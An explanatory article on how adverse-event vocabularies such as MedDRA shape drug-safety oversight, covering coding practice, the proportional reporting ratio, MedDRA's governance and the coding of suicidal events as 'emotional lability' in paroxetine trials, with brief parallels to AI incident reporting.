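# Who names AI failures, and how incident vocabularies shape oversight

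## How the names of adverse events affect what overseers see

Incident reporting means collecting accounts of harm from a product and searching them for problems nobody foresaw. Drug regulators have relied on it for decades, and medical device regulators run similar systems. More recently, researchers and lawmakers have set up versions for artificial intelligence (AI). In all these fields, overseers are seldom present when something goes wrong, so they work from records labelled with terms such as "nausea" or "device malfunction". They mostly read totals by label, so the people who choose and attach the labels have some influence over which failures overseers notice.

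Most of the basic terms come from medicine, which has the longest experience with this. An *adverse event* is any unwanted medical occurrence in a person using a drug or device, whether or not the product caused it. A patient on a new antidepressant who breaks a leg skiing has had an adverse event. The definition is deliberately broad because, when a report comes in, nobody can tell whether the drug caused the event. The equivalent AI terms are newer and less settled. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, though definitions differ on whether near harm counts. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. A company that makes a drug or device is called the *manufacturer*, and a company that builds an AI model is called the *developer*.

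### From an event to a count

Suppose a woman in a drug trial starts sleeping badly. Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, traced the route from an experience like hers to a table in a journal, and it can be lost at many points along the way. She may ring the investigator, the doctor who runs the trial at her hospital, or she may wait weeks for her next visit. Whether she mentions her sleep depends partly on whether the doctor asks an open question or goes through a checklist. The doctor may then leave it out, especially if convinced that the drug was not involved. If the doctor does record it, the wording is called the *verbatim term*, meaning the original reporter's words for the event.

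A coder then translates these descriptions into terms from a *controlled vocabulary*, a fixed list of approved terms. *Coding* means assigning an approved term or category to a described event. The database stores and counts the event under an approved term called its *preferred term*. In a trial, Schroll and colleagues note, the coder works for the sponsor, which is usually the manufacturer. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025), written mostly from inside the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a simple example in which "L hip pain", "painful right hip" and "hip pain w walking" all become *Pain in hip*. The count leaves out the side of the body and the walking, which is usually fine.

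Software counts the records under each preferred term, and a reviewer checks the totals for a *signal*, a pattern in reports that suggests a new harm and calls for investigation. The reviewer can go back to the original descriptions if someone has kept them and provides them. But when there are thousands of records, the reviewer relies on the totals to choose which descriptions to read.

Coding takes more judgement than the hip example suggests. In *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®*, Garmann, Samdal and colleagues (2025) gave 26 coders in the Norwegian public sector 11 real descriptions from the national registry. One came from a person who, after starting a migraine medicine, felt down and moody, worn out, and unusually tired despite enough sleep. The reference answer for that description has five preferred terms: depressed mood, somnolence, fatigue,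 asthenia and mood swings. Overall, 36% of the coders' answers matched the reference. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous descriptions, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. Still, because the coders worked for public bodies, a commercial interest cannot explain why they disagreed.

On routine trial data the disagreement looks smaller. Schroll and colleagues searched the literature and found only one study in which two coders worked separately on the same events. They chose different preferred terms for 12% of 260 events. One study of two people using the dictionary for the first time is thin evidence about a step in nearly every drug approval. Choices made before coding can also change the results. Trials normally count only events that start or get worse after treatment begins, and another study in the same review identified at least 26 ways of applying that rule. On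 the same test data, the different ways yielded from two to seven adverse events.

Reading reports in their original words, without a set vocabulary, is difficult when there are many of them. *Pandemic preparedness in vaccine safety and regulation* (Younus and van Hunsel, 2026) describes how the Dutch reporting centre processed more than 233,000 reports about COVID-19 vaccines, at around eight times its normal annual intake, and how the volume overwhelmed manual processing. A more basic problem is that counting events requires someone to decide which descriptions mean the same thing. Left as free text, "headache" and "head pain" are two different events with one case each. Automated screening therefore requires a classification scheme, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). (Pharmacovigilance means monitoring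 the safety of medicines.) Software can take over much of the reading, but someone still has to decide whether "worn out" and "no energy" are the same complaint, and making that decision for thousands of reports creates a vocabulary, even if it is never written down.

### Broad, narrow and missing terms

A term can be so broad that it groups serious events with trivial ones. Guidance from HHS (2025), the US health department that includes the FDA, gives the example of constipation. If that term also covers toxic megacolon, a life-threatening swelling of the colon, a few emergencies are hidden in a large count of minor cases. Coders can also cause this problem by using a vague term when the dictionary has a precise one. HHS warns manufacturers against coding facial edema, a swelling that suggests an allergic reaction, as plain "edema". It also warns against coding suicidal ideation as "emotional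 lability", as happened in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine. A reviewer who saw only the totals could not tell whether the dictionary lacked a precise term or the coder had not used it.

Terms for adverse events will always have some breadth. Große-Michaelis, Proestel and colleagues, a group from drug companies and the FDA, point out in *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels* (2022) that even a single preferred term can cover a wide range of severity.

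Narrow terms cause the reverse problem by splitting one harm into several small counts. HHS notes that if a drug makes patients retain fluid and coders file the cases under pedal edema, generalized edema and peripheral edema, the overall finding can get lost. In an example from Proestel and colleagues, one investigator writes "insomnia" and another writes "trouble falling asleep". A coder would probably file these, correctly, as *Insomnia* and *Initial insomnia*, and a table by preferred term would then understate how many people slept badly. Small counts matter most where a rule has a cut-off. FDA officials gave Pink Sheet, a trade publication, the example of suicidal ideation, which could fall below the 2% frequency needed to appear on the drug's label if related terms are counted separately.

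The FDA's remedy is to group related terms back together. More than 80 of its reviewers helped to build 104 standard groupings, including one for insomnia that contains *Initial insomnia*, *Middle insomnia* and *Early morning awakening*. Proestel and colleagues then checked the groupings against 459 trials. Where a drug's label already listed a reaction, the matching grouping should have appeared more often in people taking the drug than in the control group, and for 93% of the stricter groupings it did. This test was fairly lenient, since any excess counted as a pass, and they had not yet compared groupings with single terms, the comparison that would matter most. Grouping can also bring back the problem of breadth. The wider version of the depression grouping puts *Crying* and *Apathy* together with *Suicide attempt*. The remedy therefore depends on reviewers looking at the individual terms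 in a grouping, as the FDA expects them to do.

European regulators are less keen on grouping, at least for spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in once a drug is on sale. The European Medicines Agency found preferred terms a good level for screening, both for catching real reactions and for avoiding false alarms, and knew of no formal grouping that had done better. The two positions may well be compatible, because a database with very many reports can spread them over fine categories and still have enough in each, while a trial with a few hundred patients often cannot. Alecu, Bousquet and Jaulent (2008), in *A case report*, describe the underlying conflict between precise coding, which requires many specific terms, and finding signals, which requires bringing similar conditions together.

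Some harms have no term at all. The edition of MedDRA (the vocabulary that drug regulators share) dated 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19. In *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*, O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), who work for the organisation that maintains MedDRA, recount how a special release on 19 April added 68 terms. Until then, coders had to record COVID-19 cases under older terms. Seven weeks is quick for a dictionary that normally changes every six months, but the whole world was asking for those terms, whereas nobody asks for a term for a harm that hasn't been recognised yet.

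Overseers can still detect a harm that has no name. Some COVID-19 vaccines caused a rare combination of blood clots and low platelet counts, which was new to medicine. *Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Durand, 2022) reports that regulators had neither a case definition nor a background rate for it, but identified it rapidly thanks to close surveillance. Few products get that much attention. Regulators could also search under existing terms for clotting, which probably helped.

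### The proportional reporting ratio

A raw count of reports reveals little, because a popular drug collects more reports of everything, and a reporting database does not record how many people took the drug without trouble. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, got around this by comparing reports only with other reports. For one drug and one event, four numbers are enough:

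- *a*: reports of the event for the drug
- *b*: reports of all other events for the drug
- *c*: reports of the event for all other drugs
- *d*: reports of all other events for all other drugs

The proportional reporting ratio is the event's share of the drug's reports, divided by its share of everyone else's:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

A PRR of 1 means the event makes up the same share of reports for this drug as for the rest. Evans and colleagues treated a pair as a signal if the PRR was at least 2, chi-squared was at least 4, and there were at least three cases. Chi-squared measures how far the four numbers differ from what we would expect if the drug and event were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more a little less than one time in twenty.

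They tried the rule on 15 newly marketed drugs in the British reporting database and got 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were reactions already known, 13% probably came from the illness under treatment, and 17% needed further evaluation. The known reactions show that the rule picks up real ones. The same three conditions remain in use. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applies them to Japanese reports and adds a correction for testing many pairs at once. The European Medicines Agency found that a statistical method of this general kind could have detected about 54% of clinically important reactions earlier than routine monitoring did, according to PharmTech's *EMA database aids safety monitoring*. A pair that passes the rule gets a closer look from a human reviewer, because passing doesn't prove that the drug caused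 the reaction. A pair that fails may never be looked at more closely.

An invented example shows how much the coding matters. A drug has 100 reports, including 12 of suicidal events and 3 of mood changes. All other drugs together have 10,000 reports, including 100 of suicidal events and 1,000 of mood changes. Each report describes one event. Suppose the manufacturer codes 10 of the 12 suicidal events as mood changes.

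| Event and coding | This drug (of 100) | Other drugs (of 10,000) | PRR | Chi-squared | Passes the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal events, coded accurately | 12 | 100 | 12 | 109 | Yes |
| Mood changes, coded accurately | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.4 | No, ratio too low |
| Suicidal events, after recoding | 2 | 100 | 2 | 1.0 | No, two cases only and chi-squared too low |
| Mood changes, after recoding | 13 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | No, ratio and chi-squared too low |

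All ten events are still in the database, but they no longer stand out because mood changes are common with other drugs too.

Scattered mistakes would not have removed the signal. The two coders in Schroll's review disagreed 12% of the time. If coders misfiled events at that rate, one or two of the twelve cases would move and the PRR would stay at 10 or above. Even after losing eight cases, the signal would remain, with four cases and a PRR of 4. Losing a ninth would bring chi-squared down to 3.9, just below the threshold. The danger for a signal this strong is therefore errors that all run in the same direction. A single honest mistake could remove a weaker signal that started with three or four cases.

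The vocabulary alone can have the same effect, even when every coder follows the rules. If the dictionary had one term for both kinds of event, the drug would have 15 cases against 1,100 for the others, giving a PRR of about 1.4 and no signal. If it had six near-synonyms for suicidal events, and each drug's cases were spread evenly among them, each term would keep its ratio of 12 but have only two cases, so there would again be no signal.

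### Four tasks, and who does them

The example separates four naming and reporting tasks: writing the terms, assigning them to events, holding the records, and investigating the events. A reporting system can be independent in one of these tasks and not in another, though people tend not to distinguish them when they call a system independent.

In the recoding case, the manufacturer kept investigators from ever starting just by assigning the terms. It could have done so even if an outside body had written the dictionary and a regulator held the database, ran the statistics and employed the investigators. In the version with a single broad term, neutral coders would have made no difference, because the problem was the way the list was written. Independent coders can also be inaccurate, as the Norwegian coders show.

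Nobody can check the other work without access to the records. A regulator needs the verbatim terms to recode a sample and compare the results. If it has only the preferred terms, it has to trust the original coding. HHS asks manufacturers to recharacterise events rarely and to leave an audit trail when they do, but the trail helps only if someone outside the company can read it. Investigation has a similar weakness, since even an investigator employed by the regulator may depend on the manufacturer for the patient's details.

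The same tasks exist for AI systems, in somewhat different forms. The list of terms is often a *taxonomy*, which sorts incidents by, for example, harm or cause. Where a law requires reports, it also sets a *reporting threshold*, the test an event must meet before a company has to report it. Writing this test is part of writing the terms. It takes effect earlier than a dictionary of side effects does, because a developer that judges an event to fall below the threshold need not create a public record of it.

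## MedDRA, the shared vocabulary of drug safety

Regulators and drug manufacturers in much of the world now code adverse events using one list, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). The drug regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States adopted it as their standard, and in the EU and Japan companies must use it when applying for approval. Manufacturers still choose the term for each event in their own trials, but they can no longer make up the terms, as they used to do fairly freely.

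### The dictionaries MedDRA replaced

The FDA had a dictionary called COSTART, short for Coding Symbols for a Thesaurus of Adverse Reaction Terms. The World Health Organization (WHO) had its Adverse Reaction Terminology, WHO-ART. Some trials used the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which exists mainly to record diagnoses and causes of death. Companies drew on all of these and, according to Schroll and colleagues, frequently customised a dictionary for a specific trial. SmithKline Beecham, the maker of paroxetine, had its own dictionary, ADECS.

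Researchers who pool old trials still have to reconcile the vocabularies those trials used. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* (2022) describes how the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration gathered adverse events from 28 trials of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. Several trials had used the ninth edition of the ICD, two had used a company version of it, and one had used no dictionary at all. The trials coded in MedDRA had used at least eight releases. The team translated nearly 1.2 million events into a single release without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Where software found no match, at least two people coded the event and settled any differences by discussion. Few regulators or journals have the resources to do this routinely.

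The older lists were also short. WHO-ART had a little under 1,900 terms, and Alecu and colleagues found that 69% of its preferred terms sat directly under one of 32 very broad classes, such as gastrointestinal disorders. Those classes held 58 terms on average, while the smaller groups, where they existed, held about four. Most groups were therefore either too big or too small for an analyst who wanted to see related cases together.

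### Owners, overseers and subscribers

MedDRA began at the UK Medicines Control Agency. Susan Wood, a director there, did more than anyone to bring it about, according to a note published with Brown, Wood and Wood's *The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)* (1999). Wood also chaired the terminology group at ICH, the international body that harmonises technical requirements for medicines. In 1994 ICH adopted version 1.0, which grew out of the agency's work, as the basis for an international vocabulary. The TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, lists the British agency's terminology among MedDRA's sources, along with WHO-ART and the ICD. MedDRA also incorporated all of COSTART. In March 1999 a new Maintenance and Support Services Organization, the MSSO, published its first release, version 2.1.

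Regulators and research-based drug companies from the United States, the European Union and Japan set up ICH together in 1990, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), and three of its founding members are industry associations. Industry had a larger role in MedDRA. IFPMA, the international federation of drug manufacturers and their associations, owned the dictionary, according to slides from the MSSO (2008). It held MedDRA "as a trustee of ICH" and hired the MSSO, which was then part of the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. IFPMA also provided ICH's secretariat.

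IFPMA owned the dictionary as a trustee, on someone else's behalf, so it could not run it as it liked. A management board appointed by ICH's Steering Committee directed the work. But industry associations also sat on the Steering Committee. Gaffney (2014), in *Health Canada, SwissMedic Join ICH as Steering Committee Members*, reported that any one member of the committee could derail a proposed regulation. According to ICH, the committee agreed in 2012 to give regulators the final say over guidelines. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though ICH was not formally reorganised until 2015, when it became a non-profit association under Swiss law.

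In 2017 IFPMA transferred MedDRA to ICH, and a committee of ICH members and other regulators now oversees it. Sharma's *Introduction to MedDRA* (2021) lists the British and Canadian regulators as members and the WHO as an observer. The committee has since changed its name to the MedDRA Steering Committee (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, 2025). According to GMP Publishing's *ICH* (2025), the Chinese and Saudi regulators joined it in 2025, along with IFPMA, MedDRA's former owner and a standing observer at ICH. IFPMA's *The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)* confirms that IFPMA has a place on the committee.

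Only regulators may vote to adopt ICH guidelines. This limits industry's influence, but it has little effect on the dictionary's wording because individual terms never go to that vote.

Companies fund MedDRA through subscriptions priced on a sliding scale linked to their turnover, while regulators, academics and healthcare providers get it free. Mezher (2017) reported in *ICH Updates on MedDRA, New Members and Guidelines* that ICH had cut the rates for 2017 and would cut them again for 2018. By 2025, more than 9,000 organisations in 141 countries were using the dictionary. Sliding-scale fees spread over thousands of subscribers give any single company little financial leverage, though it may look suspicious that the regulated firms pay for the vocabulary.

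### One event through five levels

Suppose a doctor reports that a patient on a new drug has developed "hep B". The coder looks for the closest match among the *lowest level terms*, which include synonyms, abbreviations and alternative spellings. Each of these belongs to exactly one preferred term, and each preferred term is already assigned to broader groups, so the coder only has to choose the lowest level term.

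| Level | Number of terms | This event |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | 27 | Hepatobiliary disorders |
| High level group term | 337 | Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders |
| High level term | 1,739 | Hepatic viral infections |
| Preferred term | 27,163 | Hepatitis B |
| Lowest level term | 90,471 | Hepatitis B |

The upper four steps come from *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* (Bousquet, Souvignet and colleagues, 2019). The bottom step repeats the preferred term because every preferred term is also in the list of lowest level terms. The counts are for version 28.1, from September 2025, and come from LIMSWiki, a wiki about laboratory software. Version 29.0, released in March 2026, has 91,082 lowest level terms according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. About 9,400 of those are no longer current. The dictionary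 has grown steadily. Version 20.0, which the statin researchers used, had 22,499 preferred terms.

Hepatitis B is both a liver disease and an infection, so it belongs in two MedDRA classes. MedDRA allows this but marks one class as primary for each preferred term, and standard tables count the event only there so that one patient doesn't appear twice. Someone who reads only the table for the other class will therefore miss the case. Users cannot change the primary class, and the official choice does not suit every trial. When one group of HIV researchers chose the classes that best fitted the aims of their own trial, they changed 23% of the assignments. Analysts can follow the secondary links instead, but in an MSSO survey that only 12 of the 29 people invited answered, most respondents said they relied on the primary ones.

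### Standardised queries

The levels group terms well when a harm stays within one part of the body or one kind of record, but many harms don't. Marcilly, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *How to interact with medical terminologies*, give the example of a heart attack. A coder may have filed one case under *Myocardial infarction*, which is a cardiac disorder, and another under *Troponin T increased*, a blood test result that points to heart damage. Test results have their own system organ class, and nothing in the hierarchy links the two terms. Moving up a level doesn't help much, because the group for coronary artery disorders includes *Chest discomfort*, which often has nothing to do with the heart, and still leaves out the blood test.

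The official remedy is the *standardised MedDRA query*, a ready-made list of preferred terms from across the dictionary that relate to one medical condition. A reviewer runs the query on a database and gets every case filed under any term on the list. Some queries have a narrow version, which finds cases very likely to be the condition, and a broad version, which also finds possible cases. These queries replaced an earlier set of 13 special search categories, including one for haemorrhage that had 346 terms.

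People compile these lists by hand. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) develops the queries with ICH, through a group that includes regulators, drug companies, academics and the MSSO, and ICH's MedDRA committee oversees the result (CIOMS, *Working groups*). Bousquet and colleagues point out that two groups of experts could choose different terms for the same topic, or miss some, and that users are not supposed to alter a query once it is official. Marcilly and colleagues considered the number of queries insufficient in 2020, and MedDRA version 29.0 added none, according to the newsletter RegIntelHub (2026).

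A query can still find harms its makers did not anticipate. During the pandemic, safety reviewers used the existing query for embolic and thrombotic events to look for the new clotting syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination. This worked because the syndrome consisted largely of events that already had names, and it would not have worked for a harm made up of unfamiliar events.

### How a new term gets in

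Any MedDRA user can request a new term, a change to an existing one or a different place for it in the hierarchy. Companies and regulators use the same online form. According to O'Hare and colleagues, the MSSO's medical officers, who include an international panel, check each request against MedDRA's naming rules and accepted medical usage, then approve or refuse it. Approved changes go into the next release, on 1 March or 1 September. So doctors employed by the maintenance organisation make the decision, and the oversight committee supervises them without voting on each term.

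The MSSO approves most requests. For version 25.1, it processed 1,083, approving 871 and refusing 210, according to ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022). For version 29.0, it approved 1,042 of 1,380, or about three quarters.

The MSSO issued a special MedDRA update for COVID-19 before the next scheduled release. The MSSO and an ICH working group announced it on 10 April 2020, with the management committee's approval, and it followed nine days later with 68 new terms and a new group for coronavirus infections. The MSSO ran two online training sessions that reached more than 1,100 people. Another 61 terms and a standardised query for COVID-19 came in September.

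After a term is published, each regulator and company has to load the new release into its own systems. Younus and van Hunsel note that regions differed in their timetables and readiness, which slowed adoption. Terms for the less obvious parts of COVID-19 also took longer to add, and those for its lasting after-effects, or long COVID, arrived only in March 2021. Even the quick April update relied on a paid staff, an oversight committee that could approve an exception, and thousands of subscribers who already used the dictionary, none of which a new vocabulary has at the start, whether for AI incidents or anything else.

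### How well the coding works

The best-known evidence in MedDRA's favour comes from two early studies by Brown, who later wrote the 1999 article with Wood. Schroll and colleagues summarise both. In 1996 Brown took one product from each main class of drug in the British National Formulary, the standard British prescribing guide, and looked up the side effects on its data sheet in MedDRA. The dictionary had an identical or acceptable term for 90% of them. A year later Brown and colleagues used both MedDRA and COSTART to code the verbatim descriptions from a single mid-stage trial. MedDRA gave an exact or acceptable match for 90%, and COSTART for 62%.

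The difference is large, but COSTART could hardly have done better than MedDRA. MedDRA already included COSTART's terms, as Brown and colleagues pointed out, so any good match in COSTART was also available in MedDRA. One trial is also a small sample, and Brown was close to the project. More importantly, a match rate measures only whether the dictionary has a suitable word, not whether two coders would choose the same one or whether a reviewer would notice a harm more easily afterwards.

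The same trial gives a reason to doubt the last point. Coding it required 169 different terms in COSTART and 267 in MedDRA, and the list of the ten most common adverse events differed substantially between the two, even though the patients' symptoms were the same.

In another study in the review, White coded 204 reports about two marketed drugs in both WHO-ART and MedDRA, and judged 32 of the pairs, or 16%, to differ in medical meaning. In ten cases, the difference also changed whether the reaction counted as already covered by the drug's label. Companies generally have to report serious reactions quickly when the label does not mention them, so the choice of dictionary could affect how soon a regulator hears about a case.

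There is less evidence on agreement between coders. Schroll and colleagues found only one study, by Toneatti, and its 12% disagreement was between two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA. When Toneatti compared the codes at a higher level of the hierarchy, the disagreement fell to about 5%, so more than half of the disputes were between related terms. But a committee of doctors who reviewed the coders' choices found 8% of the codes inaccurate even for events that the coders had thought easy, and the rate was around 10% when the study grew to 1,640 events.

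These findings come from one research unit using a release from the early 2000s, and the study did not measure whether the disagreements changed any conclusion about a drug. The coders might agree more often with practice, or less often now that the dictionary is much larger and offers more near-synonyms. Schroll and colleagues knew of no data on either effect.

Toneatti also found that 38 of the 436 lowest level terms in use moved to a different preferred term, a different organ class or both between MedDRA versions 5.0 and 6.1. Unless someone recodes the old records, a count can therefore rise or fall between two reports with no change in what happened to patients.

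### Missing definitions, scattered terms and fees

MedDRA terms have no formal definitions, which Bousquet and colleagues regard as its main weakness. The dictionary does not record, in a form a computer can use, that hepatitis B is an inflammation of the liver caused by a virus. SNOMED CT, a much larger vocabulary for patient records, does contain such facts. Software could use them to find every term for bleeding in the upper gut, but without them a person has to think of the terms one by one, including ones like *Duodenal varices* that do not mention bleeding. Bousquet and colleagues built a search tool on borrowed definitions and tested it with eight users on five conditions. Compared with the ordinary MedDRA browser, precision (the share of selected terms that were relevant) improved by 27% and recall (the share of relevant terms that users found) by 34%. This was a small pilot of their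 own tool, but the gain is big enough to suggest that people miss terms.

Coders have a related problem, since the boundary between two similar terms may not be written down. A coder could reasonably record small bleeds in the skin as *purpuric rash*, *rash hemorrhagic* or several other terms.

ICH's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024) sets out naming conventions, and an ICH working group updates its advice on choosing terms with every release. SNOMED International, which runs SNOMED CT, has worked with ICH to map the most frequently used MedDRA terms to its own defined concepts. That leaves out rarer terms, which may be the ones that matter for an unusual reaction. Bousquet and colleagues defined 1,935 terms with the help of software and concluded that defining all MedDRA terms would take too much time.

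The next complaint is that MedDRA splits one harm across many narrow terms. In 2002 Brown, by then worried about the dictionary's growth, matched a sample of 315 WHO-ART terms to MedDRA and found that they corresponded to 943 preferred terms, about three each. The word "pain" on a product label corresponded to 168.

MedDRA's defenders reply that analysts should put the terms back together, and official guidance recommends this too. CIOMS (2025) cites European advice to list sedation, somnolence and drowsiness as a single reaction, to avoid diluting the effect. CIOMS's *Introduction to MedDRA Labeling Grouping (MLG)* (2024), written by a group of regulators and companies, offers standard groupings for product labels. A good argument for this approach is that analysts can always merge fine terms later, but can't split a coarse one without going back to the verbatim descriptions. However, the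 analyst has to know which terms belong together, which is easy for a familiar harm but may be what the data were supposed to reveal about a new one. In a company's own trial report, the company usually decides how to group the terms.

MedDRA's fees are less of a problem than they could be because regulators, universities and hospitals pay nothing. It is less clear whether a journalist or a patients' group would have to pay to check how a manufacturer coded a trial.

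### Industry influence and the evidence of bias

Drug companies have been involved in nearly every part of MedDRA. Their associations helped found the body that adopted it, their federation owned it as trustee until 2017, and their subscriptions pay for it. Company experts help write the standardised queries. All of this is documented, mostly by ICH, CIOMS and the MSSO themselves.

There is little evidence that this influence has biased particular terms. None of the 12 papers that Schroll and colleagues reviewed tested for such bias. The miscoding of suicidal events in the paroxetine trials isn't evidence of it either, because SmithKline Beecham used its own dictionary in those trials, not MedDRA.

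The most suspicious-looking example is in ICH's advice on choosing terms, though it seems more like ordinary caution with an unfortunate result than a favour to industry. The 2011 edition told coders to record an intentional overdose as an overdose, not as a suicide attempt. It told them to record "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration unless the report clearly stated that the patient meant to die. Schroll and colleagues object that such rules make suicide attempts much harder to detect in drug trials. They are probably right, and this would benefit a manufacturer with a worrying antidepressant. But the same manual tells coders not to infer a diagnosis from symptoms in general, and with good reason, since people do injure themselves without wanting to die and a coder with only one line of text has little basis for judging intent. Reviewers can also recover the cases by searching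 the self-injury and overdose terms together, if they think to do so.

A proper test would look at the requests that the MSSO refuses, around 200 for version 25.1 alone. Researchers could sort them by who asked and by whether the term would have made a harm easier or harder to see, then check whether companies' requests succeeded more often than regulators' requests. The published totals for approvals and refusals do not separate company requests from regulator requests.

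## Paroxetine trials in which suicidal events were coded as emotional lability

SmithKline Beecham, later GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sold the antidepressant paroxetine as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain. During the 1990s the company tested it on children and adolescents as well as adults. When a patient in these trials became suicidal, company coders usually recorded the event under the preferred term "emotional lability", which doctors use for moods that change quickly. GSK, a group of academics and a panel of experts working for the FDA each later reviewed the original descriptions. Their counts differed, partly because they had different access to what the trial doctors had written.

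Britain's regulator declared in May 2003 that under-18s should not take paroxetine, as Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry recount in *Duty to Warn* (2020). A few days later, the FDA advised against it for depressed young people until more data could be examined.

### GSK's search for suicidal events

European regulators told GSK that its analysis of suicidal behaviour lacked detail, and that real associations "might be diluted or masked". In GSK's *Seroxat Article 31* (2004), the reply it sent that January, the company explained that most possibly suicide-related events had the preferred term "emotional lability", which also covered crying and mood changes. The total for that term was therefore no use as a count of suicidal patients. GSK had to go back to the verbatim terms, and it did so with a computer search. A patient counted as possibly suicidal if at least one of these applied:

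- The preferred term was "emotional lability" and the verbatim term contained one of more than 40 pieces of text, such as "suic", "self harm", "attempt" or "cut".
- The preferred term was "overdose" or "intentional overdose".
- The verbatim term contained "suic" or some spelling of "overdos", whatever the preferred term.
- The patient had died by suicide, according to a search of the causes of death and a manual review of all deaths.

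Senior GSK staff then took out the hits that were clearly mistakes.

The first rule is the weak point because it applied most of the search text only to events already filed under "emotional lability". If an investigator wrote that a patient had cut herself, and a coder filed that under an ordinary injury, none of the rules would catch it. GSK restricted the search because searching every preferred term would bring in more irrelevant hits, or "noise". That is a fair concern with text like "cut", but the restriction relies on coders having been consistent about where they filed suicidal events.

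The FDA still asked for the wider search in the paediatric studies. It found two more patients, both on paroxetine, which brought the total to 39. Of these, 27 had taken paroxetine, 8 placebo and 4 imipramine, an older antidepressant used for comparison in one trial. GSK then had people read the forms and narratives for every serious adverse event in the six paediatric studies. They found another eight events that suggested self-injury, suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. All eight patients had taken paroxetine, and all were in the depression trials. GSK wrote that no version of the text search could have found these events, because of how the investigators had described them, how the coders had classified them, or both.

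All eight events the search missed were in the paroxetine group, but this could have happened without anyone treating those patients' records differently. In GSK's tables for the paediatric depression trials, 378 patients took paroxetine and 285 took placebo. If the drug had no effect and the search missed events at random, all eight would be in the paroxetine group about one time in 90 (leaving the imipramine patients aside). If paroxetine tripled the rate of suicidal events, random misses would all be in that group about one time in six. The result is therefore consistent with a real drug effect combined with indiscriminate bad coding.

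GSK disclosed the eight events but left them out of the analyses in its reply to the regulators, who had asked whether suicidal behaviour clustered in the first weeks of treatment. For young patients, GSK counted six cases in the first four weeks among 642 on paroxetine and two among 549 on placebo, and saw no sign of an early risk. The eight omitted events outnumber the six cases on paroxetine and, depending on when they happened, could have changed that conclusion.

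GSK's *Appendix VII*, a set of case narratives from trials in conditions other than depression, shows the coding most clearly because it puts the verbatim and preferred terms side by side. For a 51-year-old woman on paroxetine, the verbatim term is "suicide attempt" and the preferred term is "emotional lability". For a 53-year-old patient on placebo in the same trial, "suicide attempt by drugs" was also coded as "emotional lability". In another trial, a 20-year-old woman on paroxetine wrote a long suicide note and disappeared. The police found her that day, and she went into hospital against her will. The investigator wrote "suicidal thoughts", which was again coded as "emotional lability". The doctors had described these events clearly, but their meaning was lost when someone at the company chose the preferred terms, for patients on placebo as well as those on paroxetine.

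### Study 329 in two vocabularies

Study 329 is the best-known of the paediatric trials. Between 1994 and 1997, 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression and randomly assigned them to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine or placebo. Martin Keller and colleagues published the results in 2001 and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group.

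In 2013 an international group of researchers called on companies to correct misreported trials, and proposed that outsiders do so if the companies would not. GSK showed no intention of correcting Study 329, so Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues corrected it in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). They found that neither drug was significantly better than placebo on the main measures of depression. More relevant here, they also reexamined the harms, recoding the adverse events from the original wording.

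The company had used ADECS, its adverse drug events coding system, which was derived from the FDA's COSTART dictionary. ADECS was never a recognised system in its own right, and nobody can now obtain it. The trial protocol had not named a dictionary, but the company's report on the trial listed the investigators' verbatim terms next to the ADECS terms. A research assistant copied both into spreadsheets without the drug names. Either Le Noury or David Healy, a psychiatrist on the team, then coded the verbatim terms in MedDRA, and the other checked the results. They added the treatments only after this was done.

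Most of the coding was simple, since nearly all the verbatim terms had an obvious match in MedDRA. An investigator's "sore throat" was coded as a sore throat, whereas ADECS had coded it as "pharyngitis", an inflammation. Le Noury and colleagues point out that a sore throat in someone taking this type of drug can also come from a muscle spasm, a nervous system disorder. The suicidal events were likewise coded as suicidal ideation, self-harm or attempted suicide.

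| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious events | Paroxetine (of 93) | Imipramine (of 95) | Placebo (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article, mostly as "emotional lability" | 5 (5%) | 3 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Company's trial report, mostly as "emotional lability" | 7 (8%) | 3 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Le Noury and colleagues, coded in MedDRA | 11 (12%) | 4 (4%) | 2 (2%) |

Reading this table as evidence that the dictionary hid six suicidal adolescents, as people sometimes do, overstates the dictionary's effect. Some of the rise from seven to 11 comes from events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug, which Le Noury and colleagues counted but the company had assigned to a later phase of the study. They also say that the coding of three patients in particular is debatable. One patient in the imipramine group and one in the placebo group are only possible cases.

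The dictionary most clearly affected what readers of the 2001 article would have seen. Even by the article's own figures, suicidal events were about five times as common on paroxetine as on placebo. But a doctor skimming the side effects would have found them listed as "emotional lability", which sounds like an ordinary part of teenage depression.

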